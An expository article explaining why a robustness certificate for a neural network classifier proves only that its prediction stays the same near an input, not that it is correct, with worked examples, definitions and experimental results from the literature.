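# Why certified robustness of a neural network does not establish that its outputs are correct

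## What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's prediction is the same at every point of a stated region around one input. Researchers began to build such proofs in the 2010s, mostly for image classifiers, after they found that a change too small to see could flip a network's output. The proof does not establish that the prediction is correct, although phrases like "certified defence" encourage that reading.

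### Classifiers and small changes

A classifier f takes an input x, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and returns one class from a fixed list. In the standard set-up, which Leino (2023) uses in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, the network computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie. The prediction might be "stop sign" on one side of the boundary and "speed limit" on the other.

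This boundary runs very close to ordinary images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image, picked a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that class while keeping every pixel in its legal range. They succeeded on every sample they tried, with changes that were hard to see, and called the results adversarial examples. Random noise did far less harm. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%.

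Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on how distance is measured, and two measures are common. The first is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), a Euclidean distance of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 levels each. The second is the largest change to any single pixel, regardless of how many pixels change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies this measure by noting that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes.

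Even a very simple model, whose score is a weighted sum of pixels, is fragile. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels, so the score can change a lot even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

A failed search for an adversarial example proves little, because a better search may find one. Cohen and colleagues describe how stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound against earlier attacks. Researchers therefore want proofs of robustness.

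### The definition

A classifier f is locally robust at x with radius r if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r: f(x′) = f(x).

A robustness certificate is a proof that one network assigns the same class to an input x and to every input within a distance r of x. Some methods prove this only with high probability. The ball of radius r around x is the certified region, and r is the certified radius. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) express essentially the same condition as a formula.

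The formula contains a network, an input x, a distance and a radius, but not the true label c(x), which is the answer the task counts as right for x. Both sides of the equals sign are outputs of the network. Brau and colleagues conclude that their definition establishes that a prediction is stable, "not that it is *correct*".

A classifier that returns "stop sign" for every image satisfies the definition at every input and for every radius, so its certificates are as strong as possible, but it is useless. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a similar example. They object to the way a certified radius is usually described, as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because that description assumes the prediction at x is correct. They argue that the radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. Inferring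 correctness from this bound requires two further premises, one about x itself and one about the true label around it.

### A linear score, worked by hand

The simplest certificate needs no special method. Let an input have two coordinates and let the score be

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5,

so w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The prediction is class A when the score is positive and class B when it is negative. At x = (3, 1) the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, which means class A.

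The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to w. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so each unit of Euclidean distance in that direction lowers the score by 5. The score falls from 8 to zero after 8/5 = 1.6 units, at the point (2.04, −0.28). No shorter move in any direction can change the class, so the certified radius is 1.6, as given by the general formula |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, call such a certificate exact, because the prediction is guaranteed up to this distance but can change just beyond it.

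If distance is the largest change to any coordinate, the sum of the absolute weights replaces the length of the weight vector, and the radius is 8/7, or about 1.14.

The calculation did not use the true class of (3, 1). If an expert judges the input to be plainly a B, the radius is still 1.6.

### Three ways to certify a network

A real network has no such formula, and methods differ in how they work around this. According to Leino, a method must at least be sound, meaning that any input it certifies is robust. It need not be complete, so it may fail to certify some inputs that are robust.

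**Exact solving** searches the ball for an x′ with a different prediction. Most networks in this literature use ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is thus either on or off, and the network is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off units. A solver for mixed-integer programs or logical constraints works through the patterns until it finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. The number of patterns makes this difficult. Brau and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, and according to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had not scaled past networks of roughly 100,000 activations by 2019.

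**Bound propagation** gives up some precision for speed. In the earlier linear score, if each coordinate of (3, 1) can vary by up to 0.5, then x₁ lies between 2.5 and 3.5, x₂ between 0.5 and 1.5, and the score between 4.5 and 11.5. The whole interval is positive, so the prediction cannot change. In a network, the same calculation is repeated at every layer, and the prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is still higher than the highest possible score of every other class. The intervals are usually too wide because they ignore how values inside the network vary together. As a result, the method fails to certify some predictions that are robust, but it does not issue false certificates. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025, combines tighter linear bounds with branch-and-bound, which splits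 the problem into cases (Le and Cao, 2026, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*).

A coarser bounding method uses a single number for the whole network, its Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far the scores can move per unit of change in the input. If the top score leads the runner-up by a margin M, then M / (√2 · L) is a certified Euclidean radius, so even a large margin gives a small radius when L is large enough. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 at one image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L fixed at 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

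**Randomized smoothing** changes the classifier. From a base network f it builds a new classifier g, whose prediction at x is the class that f returns most often when someone adds random Gaussian noise to x. The certificate is then about g. Say the top class comes up with probability p under noise of standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues ask which base classifier, of all those consistent with that p, would suffer most if the input shifted by some δ. The answer is a linear one with its boundary at right angles to the shift, and for it the probability of the top class drops to

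Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), and so σΦ⁻¹(p) is a certified radius for any base network at all.

For noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The formula also gives the earlier radius for the linear score. With the same noise, the score's top class at (3, 1) has probability Φ(3.2), about 0.9993, so the radius is 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6.

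Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. To get a lower bound of 0.9, the network would have to assign about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies to that class. The procedure takes the base network, the noise level, the image, the two sample sizes and the permitted chance of failure as inputs, but not the image's correct label.

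The same is true of the other two methods. All three also rely on theorems about exact real numbers, and rounding errors in actual verifiers are a separate problem.

### Certified accuracy

Labels do appear in published results, and this is probably where much of the confusion starts. The standard figure of merit is certified accuracy: the share of test inputs for which the method certifies a radius of at least r and the prediction also matches the reference label, that is, the label in the dataset. (Some papers call it certified robust accuracy or verified robust accuracy.) For a test set of pairs (x, y), an input counts if

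f(x) = y and the certified radius at x is at least r.

The second condition is the certificate. The first is an ordinary accuracy check, which requires no certifier. Only the first condition uses the label y, which comes from the test set.

Leino and Fredrikson report enough figures to distinguish the share of inputs certified from certified accuracy. One of their networks sorts satellite image patches into ten kinds of land use. At a Euclidean radius of 0.141, the method certified 79.6% of the test patches, while certified accuracy was 74.9%. The difference of 4.7 points consists of patches that have a valid certificate but a prediction that disagrees with the dataset's label y. Certified accuracy excludes them only because it compares predictions with labels.

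*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best recent results for deterministic certificates and scales networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant to as many as two billion parameters. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection in a thousand classes.

| Test set | Euclidean radius | Accuracy without certification | Certified accuracy |
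|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (about 0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (about 0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (about 0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (about 0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows belong to two separately trained networks. These radii are small. A radius of 36/255 is used up by changing a single pixel value by 36 levels out of 255. At radius 1, the older smoothing method still does better on ImageNet. It reached 37% in 2019 experiments by Cohen and colleagues, though that figure comes from a sample of 500 images and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

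A network's accuracy is different from how often a verifier can certify it. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, identical except for the random seed, and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each. Test accuracy averaged about 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a maximum change of 0.007 per pixel, the share of images with a certificate averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Some of that spread may come from the verifier, which was limited to five minutes per image, and ten networks is a small sample. Still, accuracy was almost no help in predicting the number of certificates.

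### Inputs without a label

A certificate could include the label, so that a method would certify an input only if the prediction were also correct. This is easy on a test set. Leino and Fredrikson discuss a similar method by Jia and colleagues for classifiers that return their k best guesses. For any given class, the method computes a radius within which that class stays among the top k. In their evaluation, Jia and colleagues counted a test image as certified if the radius for its reference label was large enough.

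This method needs the true class, which is unknown for a new image. Leino and Fredrikson therefore require certification to be "independent of the true label of the point being certified". They add that using the predicted class instead would not help in this setting, because the network returns k guesses on the grounds that any of them might be correct. Their definitions require a set of top guesses to stay the same throughout the ball, which again compares the network's output only with itself.

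The obstacle applies beyond lists of guesses. People run a classifier on a new image because they do not already have the answer, c(x). If they had a dependable source for it, they could use that instead of the network. Brau and colleagues write that certifying correctness would require ground truth at the time of prediction, and that "no current paradigm comes close".

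## The two premises that separate stability from correctness

A certificate only compares a network's predictions with each other. Showing that they are correct throughout the certified region requires two more premises, that the network predicts the true label c at the input x and that c is also the true label at every other point in the region. Either premise can fail while the other holds.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

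Papers disagree about what makes a changed input x′ an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions by whether they compare the new prediction f(x′) with the old prediction f(x), the true label c(x) of the original input, or the true label c(x′) of the changed input.

| Name | x′ counts as adversarial if | What follows if no x′ in the region counts |
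|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | The prediction is the same over the region |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | The prediction is the same over the region and correct at the centre |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The prediction is correct over the region |

A robustness certificate guarantees that the network's prediction stays the same for every input within a given radius of the original. Certified accuracy is stricter because it also requires that prediction to match the original input's label in the dataset, which is used as a substitute for the correct label. Only the error-region definition of an adversarial example compares the prediction with the perturbed input's own correct label, so only that definition guarantees that the network misclassifies the input it receives.

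Diochnos and colleagues name two assumptions that together make the prediction-change and error-region definitions coincide. The first, which they call initial correctness, is that the network is correct at the centre. The second is label constancy, which they call "truth proximity", meaning that c(x′) = c(x) for every nearby x′. They consider both reasonable for images that look alike to people, provided the network classifies the originals correctly, but stress that neither holds in general. The corrupted-instance definition already includes correctness at the centre, so it needs only label constancy to match the error-region definition.

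Some tasks don't require label constancy. The corrupted-instance definition suits tasks where the right answer for a damaged input is the label of the undamaged original. If someone adds noise to a photograph of a stop sign, the right answer is still "stop sign", because a driver needs to know what is at the roadside. For such tasks, a certificate and a correct prediction for the original are together enough to show that the output for the damaged input is correct. Label constancy is still needed when the changed input is a legitimate input with its own answer, as when a few strokes turn a handwritten 3 into an 8.

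*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) gives a fourth, stricter definition, under which a change is adversarial only if it alters the network's prediction but not the label given by a reference classifier, such as human vision. This definition does not count inputs whose true label changes, including those the network gets wrong because it kept its original answer.

Few experiments use the error-region definition, even though it is the one that guarantees a mistake. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) argue in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that it is usually impossible to measure, because nobody has labels for the changed inputs. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) make the same comparison under different names in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. Their "exact in the ball" risk, the error-region version, requires the true label at every point of the ball, while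 their "constant in the ball" risk, the corrupted-instance version, requires one label per ball.

Gourdeau and colleagues use parity functions to show that a network that is always correct can still have a high constant-in-the-ball risk. A parity function takes a string of bits and returns whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, so flipping any one of those bits changes the right answer. A network that computes the function perfectly therefore has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1 once the radius reaches one flip, because every input counts as vulnerable. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is zero. Gourdeau and colleagues also draw the reverse case, where the constant-in-the-ball risk is zero and the exact-in-the-ball risk is positive.

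### The equivalence and its proof

Let B be any region that contains x, and suppose there is a valid certificate for it, so that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B. Then:

the network is correct over B **if and only if** it is correct at x and the true label is constant on B.

Suppose first that both premises hold. For any x′ in B,

f(x′) = f(x) = c(x) = c(x′).

The certificate guarantees that the network makes the same prediction at x′ as at the centre x. If that prediction is correct at x, and x′ has the same true label as x, then the prediction at x′ is also correct.

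For the other direction, suppose the network is correct at every point of B. Since x is in B, the network is correct at x. And for any x′ in B,

c(x′) = f(x′) = f(x) = c(x),

where the outer two equalities come from correctness over B and the middle one from the certificate. So the true label is constant on B, and the proof is complete.

The proof does not depend on the shape of B or the method of certification. If a certificate holds only with high probability, as in randomized smoothing, the conclusion also holds only with high probability. The proof does assume that every point of B has exactly one true label, which can fail for blurred or ambiguous images.

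The "only if" half implies that a certificate can help prove that a network makes a mistake. If a certified region contains two points with different true labels, the network must be wrong on at least one of them, because it gives both the same answer.

If label constancy holds across a certified region, the network's outputs there are either all correct or all wrong, and checking the label at x shows which. This is the best case for certification, because one label is then enough to determine correctness for infinitely many inputs.

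### How far correctness reaches

The same argument works with distances. Suppose the network is correct at x, the certificate guarantees that its predicted label does not change within distance r of x, and the true label does not change within distance s of x. Then the network is correct at every point within min(r, s) of x, because neither label changes there.

Suppose s is smaller than r and is the exact limit, so the true label changes just beyond s. The network's prediction stays the same there and is therefore wrong. Raising r with a better verifier will not help, because s depends on the task, not the network. If r is smaller than s, the network may still be correct beyond r, since most methods give only a lower bound on the distance to a different prediction. A tighter certificate could then extend the range of proven correctness, up to s.

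### One line, four regions

Suppose each input is a single number, and the true label is A below 0 and B from 0 upwards. The network has learned the boundary slightly wrong. It predicts A below 0.3 and B from 0.3 upwards, so it is wrong from 0 up to 0.3 and right everywhere else.

| Centre x | Radius r | Region | Correct at the centre | True label constant | Share of the region that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
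| −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 to −0.1 | yes | yes | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.25 | no | yes | 100% |
| −0.1 | 0.35 | −0.45 to 0.25 | yes | no | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.25 | no | no | 83% |

All four regions lie below 0.3, so the network predicts A throughout each of them and all four certificates are valid.

At x = −0.3 both premises hold and every prediction in the region is correct. At x = 0.15 the network predicts A across the whole region, but the true label is B at every point. Shrinking the radius cannot help, because the prediction at the centre is wrong. If 0.15 were in a test set with the correct label, it would count as a failure in the certified accuracy.

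At x = −0.1 the prediction is correct, but the region extends past 0, where the true label is B. The prediction is wrong on a length of 0.25 out of 0.70, or 36% of the region. Shrinking the radius below 0.1 does help here, because the true label is then constant across the region and every prediction in it is correct. But certified accuracy at radius 0.35 counts this input as a full success, because it uses only the true label at the centre.

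A perfect network would correctly switch its prediction at 0. That switch is within 0.35 of x = −0.1, so no valid certificate exists for that input at that radius, and the flawed network gets a higher standard score there than the perfect one. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case, where the permitted change covers the whole input space. The classifier with the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk is then a constant function, while the one with the lowest exact-in-the-ball risk is the true function.

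At x = 0.1 both premises fail, so the network's output is wrong at the centre of the region but correct in a small part on the left.

The size of the certified radius does not indicate whether the output is correct here either. The network is wrong at x = 0.05, where it has a certificate for every radius below 0.25, and right at x = 0.4, where its largest certified radius is 0.1.

### How far the definitions diverge for conjunctions

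Diochnos and colleagues measured the gap between the definitions on a simple problem where the true answer is known for every input. Each input is a string of random bits. The true function is a monotone conjunction, which returns 1 if every bit on a fixed list is 1, and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm has to infer the list from labelled strings. The distance between two strings is the number of bits that differ, and robustness is the average number of bit flips needed to produce an adversarial example.

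If the learned list has |f| bits, robustness under the prediction-change definition is provably |f|/2 + 2^(−|f|), which does not depend on the true function. Under the corrupted-instance definition, robustness lies between |f|/4 and |f| + 1/2. Under the error-region definition, it is infinite if the learned list is correct. Otherwise, it lies between one sixteenth of the length of the shorter of the learned and true lists and that length plus one.

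These formulas give different results when the learned list is much longer than the true one, as happened in the experiments with the FIND-S algorithm on 100-bit strings. FIND-S starts with all 100 bits on the list and removes a bit whenever a training string with the answer 1 has a 0 in that position. If the true list has 20 bits, only about one random string in a million has the answer 1. The 7,232 training strings then almost never include one, so the learned list keeps all 100 bits.

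On ordinary inputs, this guess had an average error below 0.01% for true lists of 14 to 99 bits, because both the right answer and its prediction are nearly always 0. Its robustness was about 50 flips under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition, it was about half the length of the true list, or roughly 10 flips for a list of 20.

The distance rule explains the difference. Suppose a string has 50 zeros, 10 of them on the true list. The learned function returns 0 until all 50 zeros have become ones, so its certified radius is 49 flips. The true answer becomes 1 once the 10 zeros on the true list have become ones, so it is constant only within 9 flips. The learned function is therefore correct on every input within min(49, 9) = 9 flips, but it is wrong on some inputs 10 to 49 flips away, which are still inside the certified radius.

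Another learner, the "swapping algorithm", which keeps its list short, produced nearly the same figures under all three definitions once the true list had 20 or more bits. So the size of the gap depends on what the algorithm learned, even for the same task. These are toy functions on uniformly random bits, so we can't assume the factor of five holds for image networks. But the experiment does show that the three definitions can give different figures even when the average error is tiny.

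### A classifier with a certificate everywhere

FIND-S's guess is robust largely because it rarely changes. A constant classifier, like the earlier one that returns "stop sign" for every image, is the extreme case. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it misclassifies 90% of the images, even though every prediction is certified robust.

Cullen and colleagues give a version for randomized smoothing. Their classifier ignores the input and returns one particular class with probability 0.75. With a noise level of 0.5, the smoothing formula gives a certified radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34, at every input, although the real distance to a different prediction is infinite. A user who saw only the output would see a prediction with a respectable radius, as they would from a network that had learned something.

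Theorists have to exclude constant classifiers explicitly. Wang and colleagues rejected a prediction-change measure for their own purposes partly because a network that always makes the same wrong prediction would satisfy it. The theorem on prediction changes in Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, applies only to non-constant classifiers. It covers a broad family of high-dimensional input distributions, such as points spread evenly over a sphere. Suppose the inputs have n dimensions and length about 1, and the classifier assigns no more than 99% of them to any one class. Then a change of size proportional to 1/√n is enough to alter the prediction for 99% of inputs.

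The theorem places no condition on accuracy, so it also applies to the true labelling. For any task with reasonably balanced classes, almost every input in such a space lies close to one with a different true label, so label constancy fails at quite small radii. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images form such a space.

### The theorem of Cullen and colleagues

The constant classifier illustrates a theorem in the same position paper. Cullen and colleagues prove that a certificate of a given size at x may belong to either a correct or an incorrect class. They conclude that the existence of a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked x.

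An attack on the number line shows how this can happen. The input 0.35 has the true label B, and the flawed network classifies it correctly. An attacker moves it by 0.15, to 0.2. The true label is still B, but the network now predicts A, with a certificate for every radius below 0.1. This certificate applies to the attacked input and guarantees that the network will keep predicting the wrong label unless the input moves by at least 0.1.

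The theorem is sound as a statement about what follows from a certificate alone, but a limit on the attacker's changes allows a further conclusion. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the standard use of certificates. The defender receives an input that someone may have changed by up to r, and accepts the prediction only if it has a certificate at radius r. The original input then lies inside the certified region, so the attack cannot have changed the prediction. In the example above, a defender who expects changes of up to 0.15 would ask for a certificate at that radius and would not get one. Cullen and colleagues accept this but add that an unchanged prediction can still be wrong. The premise about the centre is still missing, but it now concerns the original input.

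The theorem also does not show that certificates and correctness are unrelated in practice. Attacked inputs may tend to lie close to a decision boundary and so receive smaller certified radii. Cullen and colleagues mention this possibility but call it "only a heuristic, with no theoretical backing". How often certified predictions are wrong has to be measured.

They also argue, less convincingly, that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable and actionable information a certification method currently offers. Most methods are incomplete, so a missing certificate is little more than a reason for caution.

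### Equal accuracy, unequal certificates

The ten digit classifiers of Le and Cao, described earlier, show that stability and correctness can vary separately in real networks. They were almost equally accurate, but the share of images with a certificate differed by as much as 83 percentage points between the best and worst network.

Neither premise can explain a spread like that. The networks' accuracies were so close that correctness at the centre hardly varied, and the true labels around each image do not depend on the network. The networks differed in how stable their predictions were, or in how easily the verifier could prove that stability.

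Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which made the accuracies similar. Their claim that certification varies hundreds of times more than accuracy partly reflects this stopping rule, so it is weak evidence of how the two vary in ordinary training. The design is useful for the present question because it holds accuracy nearly fixed.

A repeat of the experiment used photographs of the surface of Mars, where the task is to tell whether an image contains frost. Training stopped at 84% accuracy. At a maximum change of 0.0009, an average of 39.1% of images had a certificate. The standard deviation was 11.8 points for that percentage and 0.198 points for accuracy.

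They also split each set of 100 test images in half to check whether networks with many certificates on one half had many on the other. For digits they did, with correlations of at least 0.966. For the frost images the correlation fell as low as 0.311, though these figures are rough because there were only ten networks and fifty images per half. So a high share of certificates on one sample of frost images was a weak guide to the share on another, let alone to whether the predictions were right.

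### Is the point trivial?

The proof of the equivalence is two lines long, and a specialist could fairly say that nobody thought otherwise. Cullen and colleagues anticipate this objection and grant that the constant classifier "may appear obvious", but they answer that the problem is how researchers present certificates.

Their evidence is the field's vocabulary, including the usual description of the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That description is accurate in the experiments, where the researchers know the true class of every test image, but not when someone deploys the network on new images whose class they don't know.

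Recent papers support this to some extent. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents robustness as important for trustworthy outputs, then defines it by comparing a network's predictions with each other. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes an unchanging prediction as ruling out nearby adversarial examples. That is true if an adversarial example must change the prediction, but false under the definition in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), where an input x that the network gets wrong is already an adversarial example, with a change of zero.

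Zargarbashi and colleagues write that once an input has a certificate, "we can safely use the prediction". They mean safe from an attacker with a limited budget, and they define a certificate correctly a few lines earlier. But the sentence would mislead a reader who took it to mean that the prediction is correct, since about one in five certified predictions in their ImageNet results for randomized smoothing disagrees with the reference label.

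The word "certificate" has no fixed meaning. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) defines the robustness radius as the distance to the nearest input whose prediction differs from the reference label Y, so an image that the network misclassifies has a radius of zero. Certifying a positive radius in this sense also shows that the prediction for the original image is correct, if Y is correct, but computing the radius requires a label. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) argued that the literature defined adversarial examples in two partly contradictory ways.

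Specialists do state the limitation. Brau and colleagues include it in a tutorial for engineers, directly after their definition of certification. Researchers have therefore not overlooked the distinction. A better-supported criticism is that the same papers move between a precise definition and looser prose, and readers need to know the field to tell which is which.

Cullen and colleagues also reply to two defences of current practice. They agree with the first, that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, but expect users who believe they have a guarantee to neglect other safeguards. The second is that certification is still basic research for technical readers, who can look after themselves. Cullen and colleagues answer that the results will reach people who cannot, particularly in industries that come to rely on these models.

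Both replies are predictions about how people behave, and the paper offers no data on how people interpret certificates. The closest evidence it cites comes from studies of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data, which examined what users expect and how explanations affect their confidence. Cullen and colleagues call for similar work on certification.

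## Certificates issued for misclassified inputs

When a network misclassifies an input and the true label is the same throughout the certified region, the certificate guarantees that the network stays "confidently wrong", as Brau and colleagues put it, across that region. In principle, this can happen for every misclassified input, as it does with a classifier that always outputs the same label. In trained networks, though, misclassified inputs tend to lie closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones. A certificate can therefore be evidence, though not proof, that a prediction is correct, and several experiments have measured how strong that evidence is. In all of them, a prediction counts as wrong if it disagrees with the reference label.

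### Certified mistakes on traffic signs

Papers on certification usually report how many certified predictions are correct. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) also counted the certified predictions that were wrong in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*. They trained four small networks on ten classes from a German collection of traffic-sign photographs and tested them on 4,800 images.

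| Network | Neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 210 | 84.8% |
| Fully connected, 6 layers | 610 | 85.4% |
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 4,852 | 92.7% |
| Convolutional, adversarial training | 4,852 | 90.8% |

Adversarial training means that the training images included adversarial examples with corrected labels.

Franco and colleagues used GPUPoly, a verifier based on bound propagation. For pixel changes, they ran it on all 4,800 images at 400 radii, where the radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel. They also ran certification for rotation, shearing and scaling on 1,000 images. These required a second program, DeepG, which encloses all the transformed versions of an image in linear constraints that the verifier can process. Because the constraints took so long to compute, the widest ranges they tried were 5 degrees of rotation and a 10% change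 in size.

As the radius grows, the verifier certifies fewer correct predictions and fewer wrong ones. The number of certified wrong predictions fell proportionally faster, so a certificate was some evidence that a prediction was correct. At a maximum pixel change of about 0.003 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the ordinary convolutional network's predictions were both certified and correct for about 75% of all test images. About 1% of the images, or roughly 48, had a valid certificate for the wrong traffic sign. About 1.3% of certified predictions were therefore wrong, compared with 7.3% of all the network's predictions.

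The fully connected networks did worse. When certified mistakes had fallen to about 2% of the images, certified correct predictions had fallen to about 50%, so about 4% of certified predictions were wrong, compared with about 15% of all predictions. The geometric certificates followed a similar pattern, although shearing and scaling were harder for the verifier to certify than rotation.

### What a modest radius removes

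Franco and colleagues illustrate their result with an example in round numbers. Out of about 100 images, the network classifies 90 correctly and 8 wrongly. (The counts don't sum to 100 because of rounding.) A user then accepts only predictions certified at some modest radius.

| | All predictions | Certified predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 80 |
| Wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Share wrong | 8.2% | 2.4% |

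The rule removes 6 of the 8 wrong predictions, or 75%, and only 10 of the 90 correct ones, or 11%. This improves reliability, but 2 certified predictions are still wrong. A missing certificate is also weak evidence of a mistake, since 10 of the 16 rejected predictions were correct.

Bayes' rule gives the general relationship. The odds that a prediction is correct, once it has a certificate, are

(odds before) × (share of correct predictions certified) / (share of wrong predictions certified).

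In the example, the odds that a prediction is correct are 90 to 8, or 11.25 to 1, before certification. The verifier certifies 80/90 of the correct predictions and 2/8 of the wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is about 3.56, so the odds for a certified prediction rise to 40 to 1. The ratio would be 1 if certificates carried no information about correctness, and infinite if they established it, because the verifier would then never certify a wrong prediction.

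The 2.4% does not transfer to other settings because the formula depends on both the network's accuracy and the ratio. If a network is right only half the time and the ratio is still 3.56, about 22% of its certified predictions are wrong. Later experiments show that the ratio can also change.

The user needs labelled images to find a radius that removes many mistakes and few correct predictions, because they cannot tell from the certificates alone which predictions are mistakes. Franco and colleagues suggest that other verification methods, such as randomized smoothing, would give similar results, but they did not test this on traffic signs.

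### Larger networks and text

In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues published results for randomized smoothing on two ImageNet image classifiers at a noise level of 0.5. They reported both the share of images that received a certificate and the certified accuracy. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share of images that were certified but misclassified. One classifier is a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The other removes the noise with a diffusion model and then applies a vision transformer, a more recent type of network.

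| Euclidean radius | ResNet-50: images certified | ResNet-50: certified predictions that are wrong | Transformer: images certified | Transformer: certified predictions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 23.8% | 91.8% | 35.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 17.4% | 79.0% | 30.1% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 12.9% | 68.4% | 24.6% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 9.7% | 59.8% | 19.4% |

A larger radius again goes with fewer mistakes, but the error rates are far higher than for the traffic signs. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and both classifiers make many more mistakes to begin with. The trade-off is also worse for the ResNet-50. Raising the radius from 0 to 0.75 removes about 76% of its certified mistakes, close to the 75% for traffic signs, but it also removes 31% of its certified correct predictions, compared with 11% for traffic signs.

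The transformer is the better classifier by the usual measure, with a certified accuracy of 48.2% at radius 0.75, compared with 41.1% for the ResNet-50. Yet its certified predictions are twice as likely to be wrong. The transformer certifies more images, but that explains only part of the difference. At radius 0.75 it certifies 59.8% of images, fewer than the ResNet-50 does at radius 0.25, and its certified predictions are still wrong slightly more often (19.4% compared with 17.4%). Certified accuracy does not reveal this because it counts both certified mistakes and uncertified predictions as failures.

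Zargarbashi and colleagues also certified a text classifier, where the radius is the number of word fragments an attacker may insert. Of its certified predictions, 7.6% were wrong at radius 0, 2.4% at radius 3 and 0.7% at radius 5. Only 14.6% of the texts had a certificate at radius 5.

### The radius as an error detector

Some predictions have a much larger certified radius than others, but a yes-or-no certificate at a fixed radius does not record this difference. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposes using the radius to decide which inputs to reject. On one small network for handwritten digits, the average verified radius was 0.0227 for correctly classified inputs and 0.0056 for misclassified ones, though each average covers only ten inputs.

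A larger test used a convolutional network with 98.6% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues rejected every input with a radius below 0.01, they rejected 75 of 100 misclassified digits and 3 of 100 correctly classified ones. That gives a ratio of about 3.9 in the formula above, close to the ratio for traffic signs, and would lower the error rate from about 1.4% to about 0.4%. Raising the threshold to 0.016 rejected all 100 misclassified digits, and all 100 in a second sample, but also about a quarter of the correctly classified ones. On CIFAR-10, where their network had an accuracy of 73.7%, the average radii for correctly classified and misclassified inputs were closer together, at 0.0017 and 0.0009.

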